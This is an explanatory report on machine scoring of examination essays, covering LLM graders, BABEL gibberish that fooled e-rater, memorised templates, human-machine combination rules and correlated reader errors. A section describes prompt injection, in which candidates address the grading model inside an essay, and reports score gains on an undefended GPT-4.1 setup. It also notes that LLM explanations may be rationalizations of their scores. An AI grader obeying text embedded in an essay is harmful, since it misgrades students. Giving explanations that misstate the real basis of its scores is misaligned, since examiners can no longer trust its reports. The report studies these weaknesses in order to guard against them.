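In the Estonian study, Karjus and colleagues had a general LLM score each ninth-grade essay on nine criteria, one at a time to keep the criteria from influencing one another. Each prompt was a single block of text containing the student's task, summaries of the two source texts, one criterion from the official marking guide with a definition of each score from 0 to 3, and finally the essay. The model had to give a short explanation before the score. The researchers then added up the nine scores to get a total out of 27.

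Suppose a pupil argues that school canteens should sell less sugar, gives one example and stops without a conclusion. When asked about argumentation, the model might write that the claim is relevant but thinly supported, and return a 2. When asked about the conclusion, it might return a 0. If the essay earns 14 points on the other seven criteria, its total is 16 out of 27.

Examiners can add sample answers with agreed scores to the instructions, such as one essay that earned a 1 for argumentation and another that earned a 3. These serve the same purpose as the sample essays that New York's teachers study before they begin scoring. The Estonian researchers included no sample answers, so their models scored essays using only the definitions.

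An LLM writes its reply piece by piece, calculating at each step the probability of every possible next piece. When it reaches the score, it might assign 60% to a 2, 35% to a 3 and 5% to a 1. Many LLM services then pick at random in proportion to these probabilities, so the same essay would get a 3 about one time in three. The explanation that precedes the score can also differ each time and change the probability of each score.

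A marking guide influences an LLM's marks but doesn't fully determine them. *Criterion referenceability determines LLM judge validity across physics assessment* (2026) reports a test with 1,151 structured physics questions, in which several LLMs received either the official solutions or deliberately false ones. With false solutions, the marks became less accurate, but the models still ranked the answers in largely the same order as human markers did. The models were evidently also using physics knowledge from their training. This helps if a guide contains a mistake, but if the guide deliberately requires something unusual, the board can't be sure that the model will follow it.

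The method is also cheap. The Estonian team spent about $20, or around 2.5 cents an essay, to score the whole ninth-grade set of nearly 800 essays with the model GPT-4.1, even with nine requests per essay. That figure excludes the cost of collecting evidence that the scores are sound.

### Repeatable scores and traceable scores

The table sets out Williamson's comparison of the four kinds of system.

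| System | Same answer, same score every time? | Can experts trace how the score arose? | Where bias can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based engine | Yes | Yes | The human scores used in training |
| Neural network trained on scored answers | Yes | No | The human scores used in training |
| LLM fine-tuned on scored answers | Not necessarily | No | The human scores and the LLM's earlier training text |
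| General LLM with instructions | Not necessarily | No | The LLM's earlier training text |

The last row assumes that the instructions contain no scored sample answers. If they include any, the habits of whoever scored them can also influence the result.

An LLM's scores vary partly because of random choice, but they can also change because the company that owns the model may update it without notice. A board could therefore start marking with one version and finish with another. Developers can lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but Williamson reports a study in which this made some models' marks more variable, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The problem may be shrinking. OpRaise, a Cambridge-led project, tested three leading AI systems in 2026 on psychology examinations from three UK universities and found that their marks stayed stable when the researchers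 repeated a request.

The small engine above can explain its score exactly: the ordinary essay gained 2.0 points for length and lost 0.6 for errors. That explanation would be little help to a student who wanted to know what was wrong with the argument. An LLM can write a paragraph about the argument that reads like an examiner's comment, but the paragraph may have little to do with how the LLM arrived at the score. Williamson quotes a warning from research on GPT-4 that the model's explanations may be "rationalizations for decisions actually grounded in biasing features".

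Ofqual's rules require a board to take account of all the admissible evidence in a student's work. Williamson points out that without further investigation nobody could know whether an AI system had based its score on only the first half of an answer. A board could test for this by altering the second halves of some answers and checking whether the scores changed. The test would show how the system behaves in general, but not why a particular student got a particular mark.

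One compromise is to use a neural network to measure qualities that people can name, such as the clarity of the main claim, and then combine the measurements with a simple formula. Experts could then trace how the formula produced the score, but they would still have to check that the network's measure of clarity tracks clarity.

### Nonsense that scores well

In 2014 Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, and three undergraduates set out to show that an essay could have every countable sign of quality and no meaning. Over four weekly meetings, they wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator (BABEL), which turns up to three keywords into grammatical-looking gibberish full of long, rare words. One essay begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life."

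BABEL's essays received high scores from all four scoring engines that the team could access. Perelman submitted 38 of them to ETS's practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scored them on a scale of 1 to 6. None scored below 4, and 16 received a 6. Length helped. Of those 16 essays, 14 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the limit, because Perelman had shuffled together the paragraphs of two essays on the same keywords.

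Cahill and colleagues at ETS confirmed the weakness on a much larger scale. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 examination questions, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. E-rater already had warnings for essays that were off topic or too repetitive, but no BABEL essay triggered one. The 2016 version gave somewhat lower scores on most tasks, though still far higher than the essays deserved. The researchers explained that the essays score well because they have correct spelling, varied sentences, linking phrases and sophisticated vocabulary, and e-rater's formula adds up such features.

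They then trained a detector to tell BABEL essays from real ones with similar scores, and it made no mistakes on 41,260 essays not used in training. They also ran it on about 435,000 essays from real examinations to see whether it would wrongly flag honest students. The paper's breakdown by task adds up to 90 flagged essays (the 76 in its summary is the figure for one task alone). Human readers had judged 58 of these unscorable, given 31 the lowest score and given one a 2, so the flags would have harmed hardly any students.

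The perfect result is less impressive than it sounds because BABEL essays are easy to detect. Their vocabulary is so strange that their values on e-rater's measure of word rarity did not overlap at all with those of real essays. The detector recognises BABEL's style and might miss other kinds of nonsense. A more general method, which measured how closely an essay's words are related in meaning, separated the two groups well on four tasks. On the fifth, in which students compare two sources, the groups overlapped considerably.

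Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", since no student can run BABEL in an examination room. He argued that the real danger was students learning to use the same tricks themselves, by padding their essays and memorising rare words. ETS had some evidence against this from an earlier experiment, in which its researchers replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores didn't change. Perelman objected that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

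BABEL's results show that a high score from such an engine is not evidence that an essay makes sense. They don't show how much a typical student could gain, and the synonym experiment suggests that vocabulary alone adds little to a score. In Australia, Perelman's criticism, in reports commissioned by a teachers' union, helped to defeat the plan for computer scoring of the NAPLAN writing test.

Replacing the formula with a neural network did not remove the weakness. *My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) describes a BABEL essay that two neural scorers gave 22 and 18 points out of 30. One lowered the score for rare words such as "legerdemain", so memorising a word list would not have helped with that scorer. Neither checked logic or grammar. Williamson cites a comparison in which shuffled words and nonsense in complex language fooled engines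 built on BERT, an early LLM, more easily than they fooled an older feature-based engine.

### Memorised templates

A more realistic way to mislead an automated reader is to memorise a template, a ready-made essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of templates in the Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect university admission, jobs and residency. The opening of one template that circulates online includes the phrase "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a gap for the subject. The English is mostly correct and elaborate, but the candidate did not compose it.

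Pearson's detector compares each essay with a list of known templates and with the wording of the question, and measures how much of the text matches neither. In a test on 106 essays, 55 of which human experts had judged heavily templated, it caught 32 of the 55 (58%) and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. Pearson chose a cautious setting to avoid penalising honest candidates. However, with only 51 essays, zero false alarms is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, which would affect many candidates in a large examination.

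People find templates hard to recognise too. When two readers judged the same 4,000 essays for templating, they agreed on only 77%. A reader seeing a template for the first time tends to give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and only recognises it after seeing nearly the same words several times. Software that compares every essay with a shared list of templates has an advantage, as long as the list is up to date.

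The detector is hard to keep up to date. After Pearson released the first version, the share of essays that it caught fell steadily. Candidates were still using templates, but online coaches had noticed that "the algorithm" had changed and were recommending new ones. Each update raised the detection rate, which then declined again, though Pearson withholds the figures. Samant and colleagues also saw an encouraging change in the coaches' videos, which increasingly told candidates that a template alone would not earn a high score and that they had to address the question in their own words and in correct English.

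Other filters check for repetition and off-topic answers, and mild cases are also the hardest for them to catch. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) found that essays padded with only a few repeated sentences were relatively hard to identify because they closely resembled genuine ones.

### Original answers

An automated reader can also score an honest essay too low because it is unusual. In the invented example, the short but very well argued essay got a 2 because most short essays in the training set were weak. A neural network has a similar problem with any type of answer that was rare in its training data. Williamson cites researchers who thought it was still unclear how well such systems handle unusual writing in live examinations.

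Systems fitted to human scores tend to underrate the best work partly because regression with imperfect information keeps predictions close to the average, since a wrong prediction far from the average adds a large squared error. If the predictions correlate with human scores at 0.8, essays that human readers place two standard deviations above the average will get predictions only about 1.28 above it (0.8 × 0.8 × 2). Essays two standard deviations below it gain by the same amount. Some of this adjustment is justified, because an extreme score from a single reader is partly luck, but essays that really are excellent still lose marks they deserve.

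The OpRaise study of more than 750 essays found the same pattern in the general LLMs it tested, even though such models do not fit a formula to human scores. They undervalued the best work and overvalued the weakest, according to the University of Cambridge. Deborah Talmi, the psychologist who leads the project, said that relying heavily on such systems would produce grading that "underestimates brilliance" and favours style over substance.

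### What LLM readers respond to

A current LLM is much less likely than a 1999 formula to mistake gibberish for an argument, but the old preferences remain. OpRaise found that AI marks were higher for longer answers, more complex sentences and a wider range of words. Good work also tends to have these features, so the finding alone doesn't prove that the systems were wrong to reward them. Together with the compressed range of marks, however, it suggests that the systems partly judge an answer's substance by these features.

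In a small experiment, Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the Estonian final-year examination, using the marking criteria as guidance, and then had the same model score them. Nineteen received the full 27 points and one received 26, while students' essays averaged 18.2 under the same scoring instructions. No human scored the 20 essays, so they may have been excellent, or the model may favour writing like its own. Either way, students who learn to write essays that satisfy each criterion could expect similarly high scores.

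No More Marking has published a more favourable account of its own LLM judges. The company uses comparative judgement, in which a judge chooses the better of two pieces of writing and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. In January 2025 it described LLMs as "easily misled and self-contradictory" in this role. By April 2026 it had used AI judges for a year, and *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) concluded that these judges reward broadly the same things in children's writing as people do. Christodoulou is the company's director of education and Wheadon its chief executive, so they are assessing a product that their company sells.

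They offer three main pieces of evidence. The AI judges chose the same essay as a human judge 82% to 83% of the time, compared with about 85% for two humans. Pupils' results correlated from one session to the next about as strongly in schools that used AI judges as in schools that used human ones. In a set of Australian schools, the AI scores rose with age as expected, quickly at first and then more slowly.

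All three results are good evidence that the judges weren't choosing at random, but weaker evidence about what the judges respond to, because older children and better writers also tend to write more. A judge that relied heavily on length could also produce a rising curve and steady correlations, and might agree with people fairly often. A direct test would compare essays of equal quality but different length, or pad some essays and see whether the judges' choices changed.

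Christodoulou comes closer to answering the question by reviewing the best essays, the weakest and the largest disagreements between human and AI judges after each assessment. Most of the large disagreements were human slips, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. An earlier No More Marking post, *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, also mentions some smaller disagreements where the company thinks the AI was wrong. This evidence is useful, but it comes from one reviewer who knows the product well, and it can't reveal a preference that human and AI judges share.

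Christodoulou also reports looking for ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges and finding none that worked. The company has not yet run the systematic attacks it says it has in mind, and it lists gaming, unusual answers and the effect on teaching as unfinished work. For now, it recommends that humans make 10% of the judgements, which means two people still see every piece of writing.

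### Text addressed to the scoring model

An LLM may follow instructions in the essay it is scoring, because it receives the marking guide and the essay as one stream of text. A candidate could therefore try to influence the score by writing to the model in the middle of an answer, a technique known as prompt injection. With an older, feature-based engine, such a sentence would only add a few words to the count, because the engine treats everything in an essay as something to measure.

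Karjus and colleagues tested the risk on 100 of the ninth-grade essays. They added a short passage of this kind to each one and had GPT-4.1 score it again with the same nine requests. Every essay gained at least 2 points out of 27, with an average gain of 6.43 and a maximum of 16. The instructions to the model contained no protection, so these figures apply to an undefended system using a 2025 model. The researchers suggest telling the model to ignore any commands inside the essay, and expect a human reader would usually notice the passage, but they tested neither safeguard. No More Marking cites IBM researchers who suggested in March 2024 that nobody had found a foolproof defence.

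Comparing two scores would not reliably expose such an attempt. In Estonia's final-year examination, an essay goes to a third reader only if the first two scores differ by more than 30%. If that means 30% of the maximum score, the experiment's average gain of about 24% would not trigger a third reading when the two readers otherwise agreed. The human reader would have to notice the passage and report it.

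## How a machine score and a human score are combined

When a person and a machine have both scored an essay, the examination body needs a rule for combining the two scores. In the contributory design, it averages the scores unless the gap between them exceeds a discrepancy threshold, in which case a second person reads the essay. In the check design, only human scores count, and the machine's score is used to identify essays that need a second human reading. In the machine-first design, the machine scores nearly everything, and people read only a random sample and the answers the software flags as unusual or borderline.

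### One essay under each design

Suppose a human reader gives an essay a 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the machine gives it a 2.5. A second reader, if the rules call for one, would give it a 3.

The gap between the first two scores is 1.5 points. If the threshold is 1 point, the essay goes to the second human under both the contributory and the check design. The body then drops the machine's score and averages the two human ones, so the candidate gets 3.5. If the threshold is 2 points, nobody else reads the essay. The candidate then gets 3.25 under the contributory design, which is the average of 4 and 2.5, and the first reader's 4 under the check design.

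In the machine-first design, there is usually no human score to compare with the machine's, so the threshold isn't used. If the software doesn't select the essay for human reading, the candidate gets 2.5. If it does, the human score replaces the machine's, and the candidate gets a 4 or a 3, depending on which of the two people reads it.

| Design | Threshold of 1 point | Threshold of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
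| Contributory | 3.5 | 3.25 |
| Check | 3.5 | 4 |
| Machine-first, no human reading | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Machine-first, one human reading | 4 or 3 | 4 or 3 |

Raising the threshold reduces the number of second readings in both of the first two designs. In the contributory design, it also gives the machine more influence, because the machine can move the result away from the first reader's score by up to half the threshold, which is half a point with a threshold of 1 and one point with a threshold of 2. In the check design, it gives the machine less influence, because more candidates' scores rest on one person's judgement alone.

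The final score also depends on the rule for settling a discrepancy. If the body took the median of all three scores, as New York does with three human readers, the essay would get a 3 instead of 3.5.

### The GRE

ETS has used e-rater on the GRE in both of the first two ways. It started with the check design in 2008, according to PowerScore, a test-preparation company. If the human score was within half a point of e-rater's, it stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and the candidate received the average of the two human scores. PowerScore reported that, as of 2015, e-rater had never contributed to an official score and fewer than 5% of cases needed a third or fourth human reader. Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the same procedure in a collection of ETS research on the GRE.

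*A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, from ETS, tested how this design copes with a faulty engine by deliberately biasing e-rater's scores to imitate an engine trained on a weaker group of test takers. The need for adjudication rose by between 5% and 8%, yet the final writing scores agreed better with all-human scoring than they had without the bias, probably because a biased engine disagrees with the first reader more often, so more essays get a second human reading. Under the check design, some machine errors therefore raise the cost of scoring instead of producing wrong results. The contributory design offers less protection, because a biased score that stays within the threshold counts for half of the result.

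Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) nevertheless argued for contributory scoring on the GRE, with human and machine scores combined for each essay and for the section as a whole. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, a guide for candidates, describes how such a rule works in practice. If the human and the computer "closely agree", the candidate gets the average of their scores. If they don't, a second person reads the essay and only the two human scores count. According to the guide, this protects against off-topic essays that fool e-rater, since the first human reader would score them much lower. It should also protect against most of the nonsense that BABEL generates.

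PrepScholar's description dates from when the GRE had two essays, so if it and PowerScore are both right, ETS changed the rule between 2015 and September 2023, when it cut the test to one essay. It is unclear whether the averaging rule still applies in 2026. ETS's 2026–27 leaflet, *Interpreting Your GRE Scores*, says only that the evaluation of essays includes "receiving a score from the e-rater® scoring engine". It doesn't mention a human reader, averaging or a threshold. The word "including" suggests that e-rater's score is not the only one, but the leaflet doesn't say how much that score counts.

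The rule for combining scores matters more now that candidates write only one essay. They used to write two (ETS, *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores*, 2025), so an odd result on one had less effect on the final score. ETS puts the standard error of the writing score, the typical size of the error in one candidate's result, at 0.40 points. In the example above, the choice between averaging and checking with a threshold of 2 points changes the result by 0.75 points. The standard deviation among GRE candidates is 0.85, so a change of 0.75 would alter a candidate's ranking considerably.

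### The TOEFL and the GMAT

The TOEFL relies more on machine scoring than the GRE does. According to TOEFL Resources, a website about the test, two people scored each spoken answer until August 2019, when ETS replaced one of them with its SpeechRater software. The website also pointed to an ETS document that seemed to describe a different arrangement, in which "AI manages most of the scoring" and people review a sample.

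ETS introduced a new version of the TOEFL on 21 January 2026, and its published rules now fit the machine-first design. According to the *TOEFL iBT Technical Manual* (Manna et al., 2025), people score the written and spoken answers that the software has difficulty scoring or scores with low confidence, and certified readers regularly review a random sample. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* (2026) states more directly that ETS's AI engine will score the speaking and writing answers.

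The machine-first reading fits the two documents better, although one passage in the manual seems to conflict with it. According to that passage, ETS sends answers to several independent raters, and more than one rater scores each test taker's answers. This could mean that two people read every answer, but then people would not need to "step in" when the software is unsure. It could also mean that different people read different answers by the same candidate, or the passage may describe how human scoring works where it is used.

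ETS still calls human rating a critical component of TOEFL scoring because people's scores train the engine and provide oversight. ETS's *Our human-in-the-loop process for scoring* (2024) describes a process in which people first score a set of answers and the algorithm learns from them. However, a candidate whose answer the software scores with high confidence may have no human reader.

The GMAT, a business school admissions test, once used a simple contributory rule. People did all the scoring until 1999, when e-rater replaced one of the readers, according to Syvum, a test-preparation site. If the two scores were the same or adjacent, they produced the final score. Otherwise, a second person read the essay to resolve the difference. If that person's score replaced the others, the example essay would get a 3. The rule is no longer used because the GMAT no longer has an essay, according to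 College Simplified, an admissions-advice site.

### Texas

US state tests are the clearest examples of machine-first scoring. Texas adopted it after a 2023 redesign of its STAAR tests, which now have six to seven times as many written answers. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), software scores every English-language answer first, and at least 25% then go to people, whose scores are final. People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests.

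The agency's report on the spring 2024 tests shows how the software sorts the answers:

1. It gives a zero to answers that break certain simple rules, and no person reads them. For essays, these include having eight words or fewer or copying at least 80% of the text from the reading passage or the question.
2. It sends about 10% of answers to people at random, to monitor both the engine and the human readers.
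3. It sends unusual answers to expert readers. These include answers with many words that the engine did not meet in training, and very short essays that somehow received points.
4. It sends people the answers on which it has the least confidence. A separate statistical model estimates how likely each machine score is to match a human one, and the bottom 10% go to a person.

In spring 2024, the Texas Education Agency had its contractor, Cambium, retrain the scoring engine during the testing period on human scores from the random sample, then rescore every answer with the new version. Each version flagged roughly a tenth of answers for low confidence, and together they flagged about 16%. The share of essays that went to a person ranged from 23.6% for one question to 37.5% for another.

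Texas sends low-confidence answers to human scorers. These answers often fall on the border between two scores, so on a whole-number scale the example essay, with its 2.5, would have a good chance of being selected. Selected essays get full double marking, in which two people score the essay and the agency adds their scores. If the two scores differ by more than a point, the agency doubles an expert's score instead. With scores of 4 and 3, the example essay would average 3.5, the same as in the check design with a low threshold.

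The process is weakest when the engine scores an answer wrongly with high confidence. A person reviews such an answer only if it falls into the random sample, which happens about one time in ten. Parents and school districts can request a human rescore, for a fee that the agency waives if the score changes.

In the third grade, 9.6% of essays were too short and another 5.4% were mostly copied, so about 54,000 children received an automatic zero without a human reading their essays. These zeros are easier to defend than a score from the engine, because anyone can check the word count.

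### The dispute over zeros in Texas

Zeros also caused the main public dispute about the system. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, reported that roughly 8 in 10 written answers on the English II test received zero points in the autumn after the change. In the spring, when people did all the scoring, about a quarter did. The agency replied that many autumn test-takers are retaking the test after a poor result.

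That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the students and how much from the engine. A comparison with an earlier autumn round scored by people would be fairer, but the redesign had also changed the essays and their scoring guides, as the Texas Education Agency notes in a presentation. The best evidence would be a blind human rescoring of a random sample of the autumn zeros. The agency later reported that every question in spring 2024 met its criteria for agreement between the engine and human scorers. That is reassuring about the engine in general, but it concerns different answers.

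The Texas Tribune reported that a separate Texas rescoring improved scores on about 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams, or over 27,000, after experts reviewed questions where students type a number, a word or a short phrase. The agency said its automated scoring engine had graded none of these answers, so this was not an AI failure.

### New Hampshire, New Jersey and Massachusetts

New Hampshire uses the same contractor as Texas for its writing tests in grades three to eight. Gibson reported for the state's public radio station, in *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*, that 15% to 25% of essays usually go to human scorers, because the answers are unusual or for other reasons. In 2024 people scored every essay because the state had introduced new questions, including narrative ones, and the software had no scored answers to learn from. That year's human scores were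 meant to train the software for later years.

Cambium projected that about 25% of answers in New Jersey would go to human scorers under the new system for 2026, according to a newsletter from ClassCloud, an education-technology company. Machines alone had scored about 90% of essays the year before, including those on the state's exit exams, so the human share will have risen if both figures are right. ClassCloud is concerned that the state is changing several things at once, because it is also introducing an adaptive test, in which the questions depend on the student's earlier answers.

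Massachusetts scores MCAS essays in two ways, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*, from the state's Department of Elementary and Secondary Education. In grades three to eight, the machine gives the first score and people then read 10% of the essays. In grade ten, every essay gets one machine score and one human score, so only these older students are guaranteed a human reader. The document doesn't explain how the department combines the two scores.

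| Test | Earlier rule | Latest published rule |
|---|---|---|
| GRE essay | Check design from 2008, later a contributory design | E-rater gives a score; ETS's leaflet for candidates does not say how it counts |
| TOEFL writing and speaking | A person and a machine scored every answer | Machine-first since January 2026 |
| GMAT essay | Contributory, with a second human if scores were not adjacent | Essay abolished |
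| Texas STAAR | People scored all written answers | Machine-first, with at least 25% to people |
| New Hampshire, grades 3–8 | Machine-first, usually with 15–25% to people | All human in 2024, with a return to automated scoring planned |
| New Jersey | Machine alone for about 90% of essays | Machine-first, with about 25% expected to go to people |
| Massachusetts, grades 3–8 | People scored the essays | Machine-first, with 10% to people |
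| Massachusetts, grade 10 | People scored the essays | One machine score and one human score for every essay |

### The essays that Massachusetts scored wrongly

The younger students' weaker protection mattered in 2025, when a technical fault caused the software to misscore about 1,400 of 750,000 MCAS essays. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report, cites the education department as saying that this was an average of one or two students in each of the 145 affected districts. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,400 essays across 145 districts is nearly ten per district.

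According to a summary of *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, someone in the Lowell school district noticed odd scores in mid-July, while districts were checking their preliminary results. ClassCloud identifies this person as a third-grade teacher and stresses that neither the contractor, Cognia, nor the state had caught the error. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent in Lowell, reviewed essays herself and described three with doubtful scores. One seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third had received a zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. Cognia then rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches, and the matter was settled by early August.

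The 10% human sample should have included some of these essays. If the errors were spread evenly and the sample was drawn from all 750,000 essays, about 140 of the 75,000 that people checked would have had faulty scores. Errors that rare, fewer than one in 500, are easy to miss among the ordinary disagreements between readers unless somebody looks specifically for very large gaps.

If a human had also read all 1,400 essays, the number of scores corrected would have depended on the design. Suppose that the human reader had scored the three Lowell essays correctly. With a threshold of 1 point, the gaps of two and six points would have triggered another reading, but the gap of one point would not. That one-point error would have been halved in the contributory design and removed in the check design, where the human score stands.

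This protection would have required people to read the other 90% of the essays. That is about 675,000 further readings to reach the remaining 1,260 or so faulty scores, or more than 500 readings for each one. The readers would also have corrected other machine errors and added some of their own. Sending a person only the essays that scored zero and weren't blank or nearly blank would have taken far fewer readings, but it would have caught only the worst of the three essays. The safeguard that worked was letting schools see the essays and query the scores before they became final.

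### What the states save

The states adopted machine-first scoring largely to save money and time. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Texas hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle reported a drop of almost 10,000 from about 15,000. Although the totals differ, both reports describe a reduction of about two-thirds.

Texas received about 3.2 million essays in spring 2024. Two human readers for each would have meant 6.4 million readings. People did only 29% of that number, or about 1.9 million, not counting readings by experts, a reduction of about 70%.

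Reported savings vary more. The Austin Chronicle reports a net saving of about $9.8 million from 2023 to 2024, while Hays Free Press, a local newspaper, reports that the engine would save $15–20 million that the state would otherwise have spent on human scorers. The two figures probably measure different things. The larger one resembles the state's earlier estimate that scoring the redesigned test entirely by hand would cost up to $20 million more a year, so it measures avoided spending. A saving of $9.8 million is at most about a dollar for each of the 9.69 million reading and language arts answers of spring 2024.

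The other two designs save far fewer human readings because a person still reads every essay. They cut readings roughly in half where the examining body already pays two people to read each essay, and save none where it pays only one.

### A trial with mock examinations

No More Marking has tried a different combination in English schools, on mock GCSE papers that don't count towards a qualification. It piloted the system, Double Marker, in 14 schools in June and July 2026, on English language and literature papers, and planned a second round for 50 schools in the autumn.

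No More Marking's *Double Marker*, a guide for schools, describes a "two-marker" system. The AI ranks all the pupils' scripts by comparative judgement. Teachers then mark a small sample against the exam board's mark scheme, without seeing the AI's results. The company uses the teachers' marks to convert the AI's ranking into GCSE marks. For example, if the AI's marks for the sampled scripts average two marks higher than the teachers', the conversion can lower all the pupils' marks. If a teacher and the AI disagree widely about a script, the system flags it, and a senior marker can overrule the AI.

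Each teacher has five working days to mark the equivalent of six or seven scripts, instead of a whole year group's. To make schools comparable, the company also takes 20% of the scripts from every school and has them judged against one another.

Despite its name, the system has AI alone mark most answers. The teachers' marks correct the AI's marks if they are too harsh or too lenient overall, but they can expose a mistake about an individual pupil only if that pupil's work is in the sample. This makes the system closer to Texas's than to the GRE's, though here human marks also set the scale for everyone. Relying on AI for most answers may be reasonable in a mock examination, since a pupil with a surprising mark can ask the teacher to look at the paper again. In a real GCSE, Ofqual prohibits using AI as the only marker. No More Marking's guide describes the combination as highly reliable but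 gives no accuracy figures from the pilot.

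## Why two automated readers do not count as two readings

An examination body that already uses software as one of its two readers could save more money by using software for both. It could still average the two scores for each answer and send large disagreements to a person, but the second score is useful only if the two systems make different mistakes.

### What averaging removes

Suppose two readers are equally accurate, so that each one's errors have the same variance, s². The error correlation, r, measures how far their errors on the same answer go in the same direction. At 0 the errors are unrelated, and at 1 they always match. The error in the average is half the sum of the two errors, and its variance is (s² + s² + 2rs²)/4, which simplifies to:

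error variance of the average = s²(1 + r)/2

If each reader is typically wrong by one mark (s = 1), the formula gives these results:

| Error correlation | Error variance of the average | Typical error in marks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A second reader cuts the typical error by almost a quarter when the two readers' errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only 5% when the correlation is 0.8.

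The formula covers only how much each reader's errors vary around that reader's average error. If both readers are half a mark too harsh on average, their combined score is also half a mark too harsh on average, however correlated their errors are. The biases cancel only if one reader is too harsh and the other too lenient.

Greater accuracy can make up for a high correlation between markers' errors. Two machines with a typical error of 0.8 marks and an error correlation of 0.8 produce an average with a typical error of 0.76, slightly better than two people with a typical error of 1 mark and an error correlation of 0.2. An exam body that cared only about the average could accept two very similar machines, provided they were accurate enough and had no shared bias. But double marking also has to reveal when a score is badly wrong.

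### Losing the alarm

Suppose each reader badly misjudges 5% of answers. If the failures are independent, both readers fail on 5% of 5%, or 0.25% of answers. If the failures have a correlation of 0.6, the share is 0.05² + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 3.1%. For 100,000 answers, that means:

| | Independent failures | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers fail | 250 | 3,100 |
| One reader fails | 9,500 | 3,800 |
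| Neither fails | 90,250 | 93,100 |

When only one reader misjudges an answer, the two scores usually differ by more than the discrepancy threshold, so a third reader can correct the mistake. The gap is even larger when both err in opposite directions. But when both misjudge an answer in the same way, their scores match and it gets no third reading. In the example, this could happen to up to 3,100 answers if the readers' failures are correlated, compared with at most 250 if they are independent.

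The correlated pair would look better in the body's statistics because it disagrees less often and needs fewer than half as many adjudications. But high agreement between two machines may mean both are right or both are wrong in the same way, and the agreement figure alone can't show which.

### A comparison of human and AI readers

*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared different combinations of human and AI readers. Thirty American college students of Mandarin each completed four writing tasks from the AP Chinese examination, two stories based on pictures and two replies to emails. Two trained human readers and seven LLMs (four versions of ChatGPT, two versions of Gemini, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored the resulting 120 texts from 0 to 6. All seven LLMs received the scoring guide and sample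 answers.

Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores into parts that come from the students, the tasks, the readers and their combinations. Researchers can then estimate how reliable the scores would be with a different number of tasks or readers. With two tasks of each type, the reliability coefficient was 0.81 for two human readers and 0.71 for two AI readers. The difference was larger for emails (0.72 against 0.51) than for stories (0.76 against 0.65).

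One human with two AI readers was more reliable than three AI readers on both types of task. For emails, however, one human with one AI reader was more reliable than one human with two AI readers. This happened because Song and colleagues gave every reader equal weight, so adding the second AI reader reduced the human's share of the score from 0.5 to 0.33, even though the human was more consistent than the AI readers.

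In an invented example of how this can happen, the human's error variance is 1 and each AI reader's is 3. The AI readers' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other and none with the human's.

| Readers and weights | Error variance |
|---|---|
| Human ½, one AI ½ | 1.00 |
| Human ⅓, two AIs ⅓ each | 1.11 |
| Human ½, two AIs ¼ each | 0.81 |

Adding the third reader makes the score less accurate if all three readers have equal weight, but more accurate if the human keeps half the weight. If the AI readers' errors were independent of each other, adding the third reader would lower the error variance to 0.78 even with equal weights. The loss of accuracy therefore comes from the combination of equal weights and shared errors.

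The estimates for the email tasks fit this explanation. Students' relative scores varied more from one email to the other under the AI readers than under the human readers (a variance of 0.433 against 0.297). Some of this variation is real, because a student may write one email better than another. But the AI readers shared this variation, so adding another AI reader would not average it out.

The study is small, and its models are now old. Its coefficients also measure only consistency, so if all seven LLMs overrated the same student on every task, the calculation would count the extra marks as part of that student's ability. The results also do not suggest that the LLMs were near-copies of one another. Scores from two AI readers correlated at about 0.54 for stories and 0.65 for emails, compared with 0.75 and 0.85 for the two humans. Researchers have to compare LLM scores with an outside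 standard to find out whether the LLMs make the same mistakes.

### How often LLMs make the same mistakes

The simplest way to get a second automated reading is to run the same model twice. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, three times each on a scale of 0 to 1,000 points. The variance between a model's repeated scores for an essay was 1,877. The variance from each model's own persistent tendency to score particular essays high or low, which repetition does not remove, was 3,471. By these figures, the errors in two readings by the same model have a correlation of at least 3,471/(3,471 + 1,877), or 0.65, before counting the model's overall harshness or any error that all the models share. At the lowest temperature setting, repeated scores vary less and the correlation is higher.

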